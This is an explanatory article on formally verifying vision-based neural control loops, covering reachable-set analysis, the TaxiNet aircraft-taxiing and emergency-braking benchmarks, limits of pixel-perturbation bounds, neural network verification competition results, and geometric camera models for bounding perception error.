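# Verifying learned perception in control loops

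## What is a camera-based control loop, and what would it mean to verify one?

A camera-based control loop uses a neural network to control a vehicle from camera images. The network is a function with thousands or millions of numerical weights fitted to example images. It estimates the vehicle's position from each picture the camera takes, and a control rule turns that estimate into a steering or braking command. The vehicle moves, the camera takes another picture from the new position, and the cycle repeats. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) liken such loops to the adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance already on the road.

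Engineers mostly gain confidence in a system like this by running it many times on a test track or in a simulator, but even a million good runs don't guarantee that the next one will succeed. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property for every starting position and every input the model allows. The proof applies only to the model, so if the model leaves out a kind of image that the camera will capture, the proof doesn't cover it.

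### Once round the loop

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides an experimental Boeing system for guiding aircraft along taxiways into a camera, a perception network, a controller and the aircraft's dynamics. Most systems in this field have the same parts.

The loop acts on the state, written s: the few physical numbers that describe the vehicle. For an aircraft on a taxiway two are enough, its distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. The camera turns the state into an image, but one state can give many different images, because the picture also depends on the light, the weather, and the skid marks and puddles on the tarmac. These are the environment conditions, written e, and the image is h(s, e). The perception network turns the image into an estimate of the state. The controller turns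 the estimate into a command, such as a steering angle. The dynamics, a function f that expresses the laws of motion, take the present state and the command and give the state a moment later. In one line:

next state = f(s, C(h(s, e)))

Here C is the perception network followed by the controller, so it maps an image to a command. The equation is the same for systems that have no separate estimate and use a single network to map pixels straight to a command. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) starts from this equation in different notation. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does the same and adds a term for disturbances to the motion.

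### Safety, reachable sets and soundness

Checking whether the loop is safe requires a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states (such as those off the runway) and usually a number of steps. The reachable set at step k contains every state the system can be in after k steps, from any allowed start and under any allowed sequence of environment conditions. The loop is safe for K steps if no reachable set from step 0 to step K contains an unsafe state. Some properties also require the system to reach a goal. For example, a braking car must come to a stop without hitting the obstacle.

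The definition lets the environment conditions change freely from one image to the next. For example, a dusk image may follow a noon image a twentieth of a second later. This makes verification conservative, because a proof that holds for such sequences also holds for realistic ones, but a verifier may fail to find a proof because of sequences that could never occur.

Exact reachable sets have complicated curved shapes, and for most systems nobody can compute them. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a set with a simpler shape that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the reachable set contains none either, which proves the system safe. An analysis is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, given its model. If the larger set does contain unsafe states, a sound analysis may still be inconclusive, because the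 system may be unable to reach those states. Proving the system unsafe requires a concrete run that reaches an unsafe state. A verifier may therefore prove a region of starting states safe, find a failing run from it, or leave it undecided, and published results usually report how much of the state space falls into each category.

### How a verifier bounds a network, step after step

Many of the networks in this field consist largely of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply a ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. A verifier can bound the output of such a network by starting with a box of inputs, meaning an interval for each input. It uses the ends of these intervals to compute the lowest and highest value of every weighted sum, replaces any negative bound with zero, and takes the resulting intervals as the box for the next layer. After the last layer,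 it has an interval that contains every command the network can issue for any input in the original box.

Plain interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. For x between 0 and 1, it gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Akinwande and colleagues summarise better methods. Some carry linear bounds through the network instead of constant ones. Others encode the network exactly as an optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could be on or off. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the box and analyses each piece separately.

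The verifier must repeat this calculation at every step of the loop. In Cai and colleagues' baseline method, it first divides the state space into cells, small boxes of states that it treats as single units. For each cell in the starting set, it bounds the commands, passes the cell and the bounds together through the dynamics, and marks every cell that the resulting box touches. The next step starts from the marked cells. Because these cells over-approximate the reachable states, the excess accumulates from step to step. Sometimes a step marks exactly the cells it started from. Every later step will then do the same, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

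An older and easier kind of guarantee is that, for a single image, the network's output changes by no more than a small amount if no pixel changes by more than another small amount. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that this does not settle the safety of a closed loop. Each output affects where the vehicle goes, and therefore what it sees next.

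### A taxiing aircraft and a braking car

Two systems recur throughout the literature. Julian and colleagues set up the first in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, and a camera on its right wing supplies one image a second. The state consists of the crosstrack position p, which is the offset from the centre line in metres, and the heading error θ. Later verification work uses a simple model of the motion, with v for the speed, L for the 5 m between front and back wheels, and a time step Δt of 0.05 s:

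next p = p + v Δt sin θ

next θ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

The controller computes the steering angle φ from the perception network's estimates of p and θ, using the proportional rule φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. It updates φ once a second and holds it for twenty time steps.

Akinwande and colleagues list the heading error in radians, which works for the sine in the first equation but not for the steering rule. In *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, their public code for this system, Katz, Corso and Strong label the images in metres and degrees, and the steering rule makes sense in degrees. An aircraft 5 m off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it gets a steering angle of −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees. If the heading error and steering angle were in radians, the same rule would turn the wheel through more than half a circle.

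The usual safety property is that the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centre line. A second property is that it settles near the centre line. The starting set matters as much as the controller for the first property, because an aircraft that starts at 10 m and points outward crosses the edge at the next time step whatever the command. So Cai and colleagues start the aircraft within 9 m in one of their tests of this property.

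The second system, also from Cai and colleagues, is an emergency brake. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its state is the distance d to that vehicle and its own speed v. The perception network estimates the distance from an image of 32×32 pixels, while the controller receives the true speed directly. This controller is itself a neural network, a product of training by trial and error in simulation, with two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. Twenty times a second it issues a braking command u between 0 and 1. With Δt again 0.05 s, the motion is:

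next d = d − v Δt

next v = v − (2.53 + 5.40u) Δt

Akinwande and colleagues take the two constants, in m/s², from the released model. Cai and colleagues give 0.0042 and 0.009 instead. The two pairs agree if Cai and colleagues' values are the speed lost per time step, as a fraction of 30 m/s.

The states of interest cover distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into a grid of 100×100 cells that each span 0.6 m and 0.3 m/s. The car is safe if its speed reaches zero before the distance does. Akinwande and colleagues follow each run for 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, which is just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to stop even if the controller never commands braking.

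### Two networks called TaxiNet

Two quite different perception networks in the taxiing literature are called TaxiNet, and a result about one does not carry over to the other.

Julian and colleagues built the small network so that a verifier could handle it. Their procedure takes a colour image of 200×360 pixels, crops out the sky and the nose of the aircraft, and converts the rest to grey. It then divides the picture into 128 squares, replaces each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, and shifts all the values so that the mean brightness is always the same. The network receives the resulting grid of 8×16 grey values. Boeing's network takes in the full colour image. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a similar arrangement around Boeing's network, with the camera on the right wing and a handwritten controller that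 steers using the estimated offset and heading.

| | Small taxiing network | Boeing's TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 8×16, grey | 360×200, colour |
| Numbers in one image | 128 | 216,000 |
| Size of the network | 3 hidden layers, 32 ReLUs | 24 layers |
| Unsafe beyond | 10 m from the centre line | 8 m from the centre line |

Akinwande and colleagues call the small network TinyTaxiNet, which avoids the confusion, but others do not. For example, *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for probabilistic verification, uses just TaxiNet for the benchmark with the Cessna and the proportional steering rule. Image size is the quickest way to tell which network a paper refers to.

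### The same problems without a camera

If the controller knows the state exactly, h(s, e) is s, so the next state is f(s, C(s)) and no longer depends on the environment conditions. Most verification research has studied this case, which Akinwande and colleagues treat as a special case of the camera-based loop.

The taxiing aircraft is close to a textbook exercise. Near the centre line, the sine and tangent are almost straight lines, so the state after one second is approximately a fixed linear function of the state before. Its eigenvalues have size 0.77, so deviations die away by roughly 23 per cent a second. Starting 5 m from the line with a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts out to about 5.6 m while it turns, then comes back to within a metre of the line after about 12 seconds.

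The same system shows how an over-approximation arises. In the box of states with p between 5.0 and 5.2 m and θ between 10 and 10.5 degrees, the steering rule gives commands between −8.5 and −8.1 degrees. If the verifier combines the lowest heading with the lowest command and the highest with the highest, it gets a heading after one second of between 1.5 and 2.3 degrees. The true range is 1.7 to 2.1. The surplus comes from combinations of heading and command that cannot occur, since a larger heading error always brings a stronger correction. Smaller boxes reduce the surplus, and with only two state variables the verifier can easily use smaller ones.

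Braking is a little harder because the controller is a network and has no short formula, but much of the answer still follows from the physics. Full braking gives 7.93 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. In just under a third of the states on the grid, no controller could prevent the collision. For the rest, one has to show that the network brakes early enough. Cai and colleagues note that the networks in a 2023 competition for such verifiers generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers. The braking controller is larger, but it has only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the two-dimensional input box into very fine pieces before the computation becomes impractical. Mitra and colleagues similarly say that controllers and dynamics in general can be complex, but that existing methods can deal with them.

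With the camera back in the loop, the controller acts on estimates, and their errors affect the motion. If the heading estimate is always 5 degrees too high, the steering rule makes the aircraft settle about 3 m to one side of the line, though the error on each image along the way may look minor. To rule out such an error, the verifier has to reason about the network that reads the pixels. Splitting the input box no longer helps much. Even for the small taxiing network, halving the range of each of the 128 pixels once would produce 2 to the power of 128 pieces, a 39-digit number. Most combinations of pixel values in those pieces look nothing like a runway, so the verifier should consider only the images that the camera can produce. That set depends on h, and nobody has a formula for h for a real camera in a real place.

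## Why is perception harder to verify than the rest of the loop?

A verifier that has no formula for h, the function from state and environment conditions to image, faces three problems. First, nobody can define the set of images it should check. Second, images have too many dimensions for the methods that work on states. Third, one state can produce many images, and how often each occurs changes with place and time. Modern perception networks are also so large that even a well-defined question about one may be too hard to answer.

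### No definition of a valid image

A network verifier checks whether the output stays out of a set Y for every input in a set X. The tools usually require X to be a region that linear inequalities can describe, such as the distances d with 4 ≤ d ≤ 6 metres. Cai and colleagues consider the corresponding requirement for a camera, that the network should recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. A driver would understand this requirement, but it doesn't define a set of pixel arrays that could serve as X.

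A definition would need a test that decides whether any array of pixels shows a car at a given distance. A program that could do this reliably would already be a perfect perception system, so it could replace the network being verified.

The correct output of a perception system is much easier to specify than its input. Mitra and colleagues point out that it is unrealistic to specify lane markings by the colour density of pixels. However, a lane detector should simply report the true distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane.

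### Counting cells

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) analysed the small taxiing network on a grid of states. It divided the crosstrack position, from −11 to 11 m, and the heading error, from −30 to 30 degrees, into 128 bins each. This gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree, which a computer can work through one at a time. The network's input image has 128 pixels, and dividing the brightness of each into 128 bins would give 128 to the power of 128 cells, or about 10^270. For Boeing's TaxiNet, which takes in 216,000 numbers, even two bins per number would give a cell count about 65,000 digits long.

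This argument rules out only the methods that divide the whole space of images into pieces. A verifier can instead treat a large box of images as one piece. Its bounds are then sound but often too loose to prove anything.

The dimension is high partly because the formula for h is missing. With a formula, the verifier could start from a box of states and environment conditions, and the pixels would be intermediate results, like the outputs of a hidden layer. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this by joining the small taxiing network to a second network that produces the runway image from four numbers. Nine of the thirteen tools in the competition correctly answered all 60 questions about the combined network.

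### One state, many images

The command C(h(s, e)) can take many values for the same state s, and a proof has to cover all of them. The command can vary even in a simulator with steady weather, because the state of the taxiing aircraft doesn't include its distance along the runway. The centre-line dashes therefore come into view and disappear while the state stays the same. Katz and colleagues took their 10,000 training images from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work.

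Disturbances to the motion are easier to describe than disturbances to perception. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify closed loops with neural controllers. One of the competition's benchmarks is a simple car model with an unknown error in the acceleration, which the specification limits to between −0.0001 and 0.0001. Two bounds on a single number are enough to describe this error, whereas a comparable description of a wet taxiway would need the position, outline and reflection of every puddle.

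How often each condition occurs also varies. The sun is low in the morning and evening, and skid marks build up as aircraft land. Error rates measured at one airport in June may be wrong for another airport, or for the same one in January. This distribution shift affects any substitute for h that relies on collected images.

Errors can also persist from one image to the next. A long shadow beside the centre line may stay in view for many seconds and bias every heading estimate in the same direction, so the aircraft settles off the line. Errors of the same size that alternate in sign would largely cancel. A test set of unrelated images gives the average size of the error but doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

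### Why small pixel changes are no substitute

Much of the work on verifying image networks avoids the question of which images are valid. It proves only that the network's output stays nearly the same when each pixel of a test image changes by at most a small amount ε. Researchers often call the set of images within this limit a pixel ball. The method needs no knowledge of h, and it suits sensor noise and attacks that alter pixels slightly, such as the noise attacks that Julian and colleagues used against the taxiing network.

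A ball that lets each pixel's brightness change by up to ε doesn't suit movement or changes of scene. Suppose a camera has a single row of eight pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, and sees a white line one pixel wide. When the line moves by one pixel, one value falls from 1 to 0 and its neighbour rises from 0 to 1, so a ball that contains both pictures needs ε = 1. But that ball also contains every other pattern, including all white, all black and a chequered row. Only eight of the 256 patterns in pure black and white show the line. If ε is instead 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary digital image, the ball covers only movements of up to 1/255 of a pixel's width.

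In real scenes, a shadow, a skid mark or a low sun changes many pixels by large amounts, and Katz and colleagues note that noise bounds miss such variation. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) adds that a slight change of camera angle could alter every pixel in the image. A pixel bound wide enough to allow for this would be too loose to be useful.

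The competition has a benchmark that translates camera movement into pixel bounds. The task is to recognise indoor objects while the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. The specification gives the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. Each counterexample is a combination of pixel values within these bounds, so it may be an image that no camera would record. By comparison, a cell in the braking car's grid is 0.6 m long, 30,000 times the full range of that camera movement.

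Networks trained for larger balls are also less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list networks that their developer trained specifically to make such proofs possible, on small photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, the better of two networks by proof rate classified 84 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the result for 66 per cent. With ε = 8/255, these figures were 57 and 35 per cent. A change of 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the brightness range, comparable to a very faint shadow.

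### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The verification competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and a year later there were 11 teams and 30 benchmarks. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, a tool that carries linear bounds through a network and splits the problem where they are too loose. Its results on five of the image benchmarks vary widely:

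| Task | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, attention layers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects, tiny camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

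The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet16, by far the largest network in the table, probably because the changes to the images are small. A ReLU is hard to analyse only if its input could be either positive or negative. If the bounds on the input settle its sign, the ReLU either passes the input on or returns zero, and both are linear. A small enough change to the image leaves the sign settled for most ReLUs. Another benchmark in the competition rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but the sign is settled for fewer ReLUs, which makes the networks harder to verify.

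A control loop needs proofs over much larger sets of images, so the result for VGGNet16 doesn't mean that a driving network of the same size can be verified. Object detection, which is closer to what a car needs, appears in the competition only in simplified form. The benchmark replaces the main part of a standard detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52×52 pixels.

The closed-loop competition uses even smaller networks, which take the state directly as input. Its cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and the controller for the simple car model has a single hidden layer of 500. All 12 benchmarks are the same as in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods still can't handle the very large networks used in many real applications.

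The published figures for deployed systems are vague. Mitra and colleagues say that perception networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic ones, but they don't name a specific system. A network with one billion parameters would be about seven times the size of VGGNet16 and more than 13,000 times the size of the attention networks in the table.

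### Why attention layers are hard to bound

The attention networks are the smallest in the table, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the questions about them undecided. Its developers, who proposed the benchmark, had already cut the networks to two or three layers. The resulting networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The developers had also removed the questions that a simple method could answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions. However, the benchmark contains hardly any false statements that could expose an unsound tool, and ACT was penalised for ten answers on other benchmarks.

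An attention network cuts the image into patches and repeatedly updates each patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches. To find the weights, it first computes a score for each patch, s₁ to s_K. The weight of patch j is then

exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Transformers apply a softmax to attention scores, and the scores are themselves hard to bound because each is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the image. In an ordinary layer, one factor is always a fixed weight. If a verifier tracks only that two factors lie between −1 and 1, it must allow for any product between −1 and 1, even if the factors are always equal and their product is never negative. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) warns that an established linear bound on these products may be too loose for real-world models.

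The softmax then makes every weight depend on every score. If two patches both have scores between 0 and 1, those intervals alone allow the first patch's weight to be anything from 0.27 to 0.73. The true weight is always 0.5 if the two scores are always equal, but the intervals don't show whether they are.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) derives the best possible bound from such intervals. It proves that a weighted average of this kind is smallest when each score is at one end of its interval. A verifier that sorts the patches by the values to be averaged has to check only K + 1 combinations of endpoints instead of 2^K. On a task with handwritten zeros and ones, 49 patches and ε = 0.03, the bound raised the share of proved cases from 46.5 to 92.5 per cent. For all ten digits, with 16 patches and ε = 0.02, the share rose only from 3 to 13 per cent.

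Even the best bound proves fewer cases as the number of patches grows. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's synthetic tests, the share of proved cases was 18 per cent with 4 patches, 5 per cent with 8, below 1 per cent with 16 and zero with 32 or more. A 224×224-pixel photograph divided into 16×16-pixel patches has 196. Better results would require verifiers to track how the scores vary together, information that the intervals discard.

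### Is perception the weakest link?

Perception is arguably the hardest part of the loop to verify because the other parts have usable mathematical descriptions. Existing methods can at least attempt a proof given the dynamics, the controller and a sound bound on the commands for each state. Nobody can supply that bound for a real camera without further assumptions about the images, so the final guarantee depends on those assumptions. This doesn't imply that perception causes most accidents or that the rest of the proof is easy.

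The rest of the loop can also be hard to verify. Cai and colleagues kept the image model and the controller fixed and changed only how they computed the reachable sets. For the braking car, the older method could not prove any state safe, while theirs could. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method's final reachable set was 175 per cent larger than theirs. Part of the excess came from treating the state and the command as independent, and part from rounding the result up to whole cells after each step. The closed-loop competition relies on narrow starting sets even without a camera in the loop. Its simple car model starts from a box only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and has to reach its goal within 10 seconds.

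An error in the dynamics model is more dangerous than over-approximation, because the proof then applies to a vehicle that behaves differently from the real one. If a wet road reduces the car's maximum deceleration by a tenth, its stopping distance from 30 m/s grows from 57 to 63 m. A perception network that overestimated the distance to the obstacle by 6 m could do about as much harm.

Engineers can account for a wet road by measuring the brakes in different conditions and giving the verifier an interval for the deceleration, which adds one variable to the problem. But a perception network's error depends on the whole image, and measurements on some images don't by themselves bound the error on others. A proof about the whole vehicle also needs better dynamics models and tighter reachable sets, but these don't bound the perception error.

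## Can geometry describe what a camera will see?

If engineers know the exact shapes in a scene and the optics of the camera, the laws of perspective give a formula for h. A runway is a good candidate because its edges are straight and its dimensions are published. The formula describes how the image changes with the state, but not with light, weather or dirt.

### From a point on the runway to a pixel

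A pinhole camera is a box with a tiny hole at the front and a grid of light sensors at the back. Light travels in a straight line from each point of the scene through the hole. Suppose a point is a distance Z in front of the hole and X to the right of the camera's axis, and the sensors are a distance l behind the hole. The ray forms two triangles with the same angles, one outside the box and one inside, so the offset x on the sensor grid satisfies x/l = X/Z. The vertical offset Y follows the same rule. With F for the distance l measured in pixel widths, the position in the image is:

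column = F X/Z

row = F Y/Z

The camera then rounds both numbers to whole pixels.

Take F = 1,000 and a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long. An aircraft descends at 3 degrees towards the middle of the near end, with its camera level and pointing along the centre line. The right edge of the runway is always 20 m to the right, and its two ends appear at these distances from the centre of the image, in pixels:

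| Distance to runway | Height | Near end of the edge | Far end of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 52.4 m | 20.0 right, 52.4 down | 5.0 right, 13.1 down |
| 500 m | 26.2 m | 40.0 right, 52.4 down | 5.7 right, 7.5 down |
| 250 m | 13.1 m | 80.0 right, 52.4 down | 6.2 right, 4.0 down |

The near end stays in the same row as long as the aircraft keeps to its path. If the aircraft is 5 m too high at 500 m, the near end drops by ten rows, which a controller can use to correct the height.

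If the aircraft pitches, the calculation must first rotate every point into the camera's own axes. Raising the nose by 1 degree at 500 m moves the near end down by 17.5 rows, as much as climbing 8.8 m would. The two cases differ at the far end, which is 25 rows below the image center after the pitch and 10 rows below it after the climb.

### Turning the camera into a network

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) rewrite the pinhole equations as a neural network. Its weights follow from the camera and the runway, so it needs no training. They attach it to the front of the controller, and the combined network maps the state of a landing aircraft directly to a command. An ordinary network verifier can then analyse it. The image has 16×16 pixels, each of which is 1 if a runway edge crosses it and 0 otherwise.

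The main obstacle is the division by Z. A ReLU network can compute only functions made of flat pieces, and X/Z is curved. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, instead of by its position and pitch. This moves the division into the equations of motion, which the network verifier doesn't have to handle.

The network still has to compute which pixels the edge crosses. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. For each side of a pixel, this test takes four numbers whose signs show which side each end is on. Each number is a weighted sum of the new coordinates, which include a product of other coordinates because the sums need it. Comparing signs requires only absolute values, and |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The complete test uses 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000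 for both edges across all pixels, compared with 256 ReLUs in the controller.

To verify the loop, the method divides the new coordinates into 4,096 cells and computes the command at the centre of each. It then finds how far commands elsewhere in a cell can differ from the central one before the safety property fails. This limit was 1.1 radians per second. A network verifier then checks that the combined network stays within the limit in each cell. This took 76 seconds per cell on average, or about 86 hours if all the cells were checked one at a time. The published timings cover 100 random cells and the first 500.

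The controller passed, but the property checked was modest. The aircraft had to avoid an unsafe region that the paper specifies by a single state, 800 m along the runway axis at a height of 200 m and a pitch of 1 radian. The check covered only two seconds of the landing, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The limit of 1.1 radians per second is also very loose, as it allows the commanded pitch rate to vary by 63 degrees per second within a cell.

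Larger images would need many more ReLUs. At the same rate, an image the size of Boeing's TaxiNet input would need almost 10 million for two runway edges alone.

### Regions with identical images

Rounding to whole pixels can avoid the need to analyse the network. In the runway example, when the aircraft is 500 m away, the near end of the edge falls in the same pixel row at every height from 26.0 to 26.5 m. If all other points also stay in their pixels, the image is identical throughout this range, so the command is too.

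In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues apply this idea to scenes made of coloured triangles, the standard representation in computer graphics. In their camera model, the image depends only on which pixel each corner of a triangle falls in. If a triangle extends beyond the picture, the points where its sides cross the border also count as corners. An image-invariant region is a set of camera positions that all give the same image. If the camera always points in the same direction, linear inequalities describe such a region, and standard solvers can handle them.

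The algorithm follows a vehicle from a starting region to a target:

1. It picks a position in the starting region, computes the image-invariant region around it, and repeats this until such regions cover the whole starting region.
2. It renders one image for each region and runs the network on it once.
3. It moves the whole region according to the resulting command and checks whether the volume swept out on the way touches an obstacle.
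4. It divides the moved region into image-invariant regions again and continues until everything has reached the target or something has collided.

The algorithm reports "safe" if and only if every trajectory of the model is safe. The size and type of the network hardly matter, because the algorithm only runs the network.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and each extra corner in the scene can divide the regions further. Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on a model of a drone that follows a road, and found the basic algorithm effective in scenes of around 100 triangles. They also describe a version that groups neighbouring regions with the same command and moves them together. If a group hits an obstacle, the algorithm traces the collision backwards to check whether any real trajectory leads to it.

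The drone is a point that moves at exactly the velocity the controller commands, and its camera never turns. A landing aircraft has to pitch, and that rotation would add sines and cosines to the inequalities, so the regions would no longer have flat sides.

### Bounds on every pixel

A less exact description of the images makes it possible to analyze much larger scenes. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues replace the separate images from a region of camera positions with one interval image, which gives each pixel a lowest and highest value for red, green and blue over the whole region.

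Objects can hide each other, so the method also computes an interval for the distance to each triangle at each pixel. In the paper's example, a red triangle is in front of a green one on a white background. At one pixel, the red triangle is always visible at a distance of 10 to 10.5, while the green one is never closer than 20, so the pixel must be red. At another, the red triangle covers the pixel from only some positions, so the pixel may be red, green or white. All three colour intervals then run from 0 to 255, which also allows blue and black, colours the camera would never record there.

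The interval image is therefore an over-approximation, like the pixel balls of the previous section, but its width comes from the geometry. The verifier α,β-CROWN determines which of a fixed list of directions the network could choose for that image, and the algorithm follows each of them. If a path hits an obstacle, the algorithm goes back, splits the region and tries again with tighter intervals. After a set number of attempts it falls back on image-invariant regions, so the final answer is still exact for the model. Habeeb and colleagues report that this works in scenes with tens of thousands of edges. However, the verifier now has to analyse the network, so the network's size matters again.

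Interval images ignore the fact that pixels change together. Estornell and colleagues keep part of this connection by bounding each pixel with linear functions of the movement. Their method works as follows for Acrobot, a simulated pendulum of two linked arms:

1. It cuts the picture into the background and the two arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates about the end of the first.
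2. For a given range of joint angles, it computes a lower and an upper bound for each pixel of each arm. Both bounds are linear functions of the arm's rotation and, for the second arm, its displacement.
3. It layers the arms over the background and combines the bounds.
4. It carries the result through the controller and the dynamics to get an over-approximation of the states at the next step.

The controllers had six layers and took colour images of up to 100×100 pixels. Bounding the images for one step took 26 seconds for Acrobot at that size and 4 seconds for a single pendulum. The reachable sets were useful for several steps but grew looser over time, especially for Acrobot's second arm. They also tended to be looser for larger images. This may be because larger images are harder to bound, or because each image size had its own controller and some controllers behaved more erratically.

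The method suits flat, simulated pictures that separate cleanly into moving parts. It is less suited to real scenes, where objects cast shadows on each other and perspective changes, as when an aircraft descends toward a runway.

### Designing the estimator around the geometry

The methods described so far try to verify a finished network. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) instead use geometry to train a network and bound its error. The network estimates a camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to a flat object of known shape. They tested it on a road sign and on a 30 by 10 cm model of runway markings.

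A fixed network first turns any pose into a black-and-white image of the object. A pixel is inside a convex shape if it lies on the same side of every edge, so the network again relies mostly on sign tests. The estimator is trained on these images, then tested on a regular grid of poses 50 mm and 5 degrees apart. Its largest error on the grid is ε.

The error between grid points depends on how fast the image and the estimate can change. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much a function's output changes per unit change of input. Let L₁ be this constant for the camera, L₂ for the estimator, and η the grid spacing. The bound is then:

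largest error ≤ ε + η (L₁L₂ + 1)

For the road sign, this gives 375.4 + 50 × (1 × 0.1651 + 1) = 433.7 mm. The full formula has another term for different poses that produce the same image, but it is zero here because the grid has no such poses.

| | Road sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from camera | 0.35–1.5 m | 1.2–4.0 m |
| Median error in tests | 57 mm, 1.7° | 128 mm, 2.5° |
| Largest error on the grid | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
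| Certified bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |
| Largest error of a constant guess | 816 mm, 45° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

The last row, calculated from the range of poses in the experiment, is for an estimator that ignores the image and always answers with the middle of that range. The certified bound is clearly better than this for the road sign but worse for the runway markings, although the network's typical error is small. Most of the bound comes from the worst poses on the grid, not from the gaps between them. Training also kept the network's weights small so that its output would change slowly, which probably made it less accurate.

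The value of 1 for L₁ is also questionable. A black-and-white pixel changes all at once, so an arbitrarily small movement can alter the image by a whole pixel, and no finite Lipschitz constant exists for such a camera. The argument could work with a weaker condition that limits how many pixels can change between any pose and the nearest one on the grid, but the guarantee would then depend on proving that limit.

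With geometry this precise, a program can also solve for the pose without a learned network. Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their estimator with five such solvers. On the road sign, the most accurate solver had a median position error of 3.7 mm, compared with 57 mm for the network. But even the most reliable solver found no acceptable answer for 14 per cent of the poses. The solvers also sometimes got the orientation wrong by more than 60 degrees, because the sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. The network's operating range excludes the other matching orientations.

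### Light, texture and unexpected objects

Geometric models do not need a learned image generator, whose pictures may differ from real ones in unknown ways. Engineers can measure a runway and calibrate a camera, and if a proof fails, they can trace the problem to a particular edge or pixel. But these models leave out most environmental conditions. Mitra and colleagues, in their comparison of verification methods, list the environment of the geometric approaches as deterministic, meaning that each state has exactly one image.

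Some of the missing effects would be fairly easy to add. A uniform change in brightness or contrast multiplies every pixel by one number and adds another, and Estornell and colleagues' definitions already allow for this, although their experiments change only the geometry. Shadows of known objects can also be computed from the geometry if the sun's position is known. Worn paint, reflections on wet tarmac, glare and motion blur are harder, because they depend on details that nobody has measured. An unexpected vehicle on the runway is absent from the model. Scenes reconstructed from photographs, for example with neural radiance fields, could look more realistic, but Estornell and colleagues point out that images from learned models may not yield true over-approximations.

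Habeeb and colleagues defend the use of synthetic scenes by citing an earlier study, in which 93.3 per cent of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. That is encouraging for testing, but about one in 15 was still unsafe on the track, and a proof about the simulated scene could not have ruled out those failures.

The omissions matter least when the task depends on a few standard, high-contrast shapes and the vehicle has a safe alternative if it can't find them. Landing on a marked runway comes close to this. The software can reduce the photograph to black and white before the network processes it, removing much of the texture and lighting. The guarantee then depends on the black-and-white image nearly matching the one the geometry predicts.

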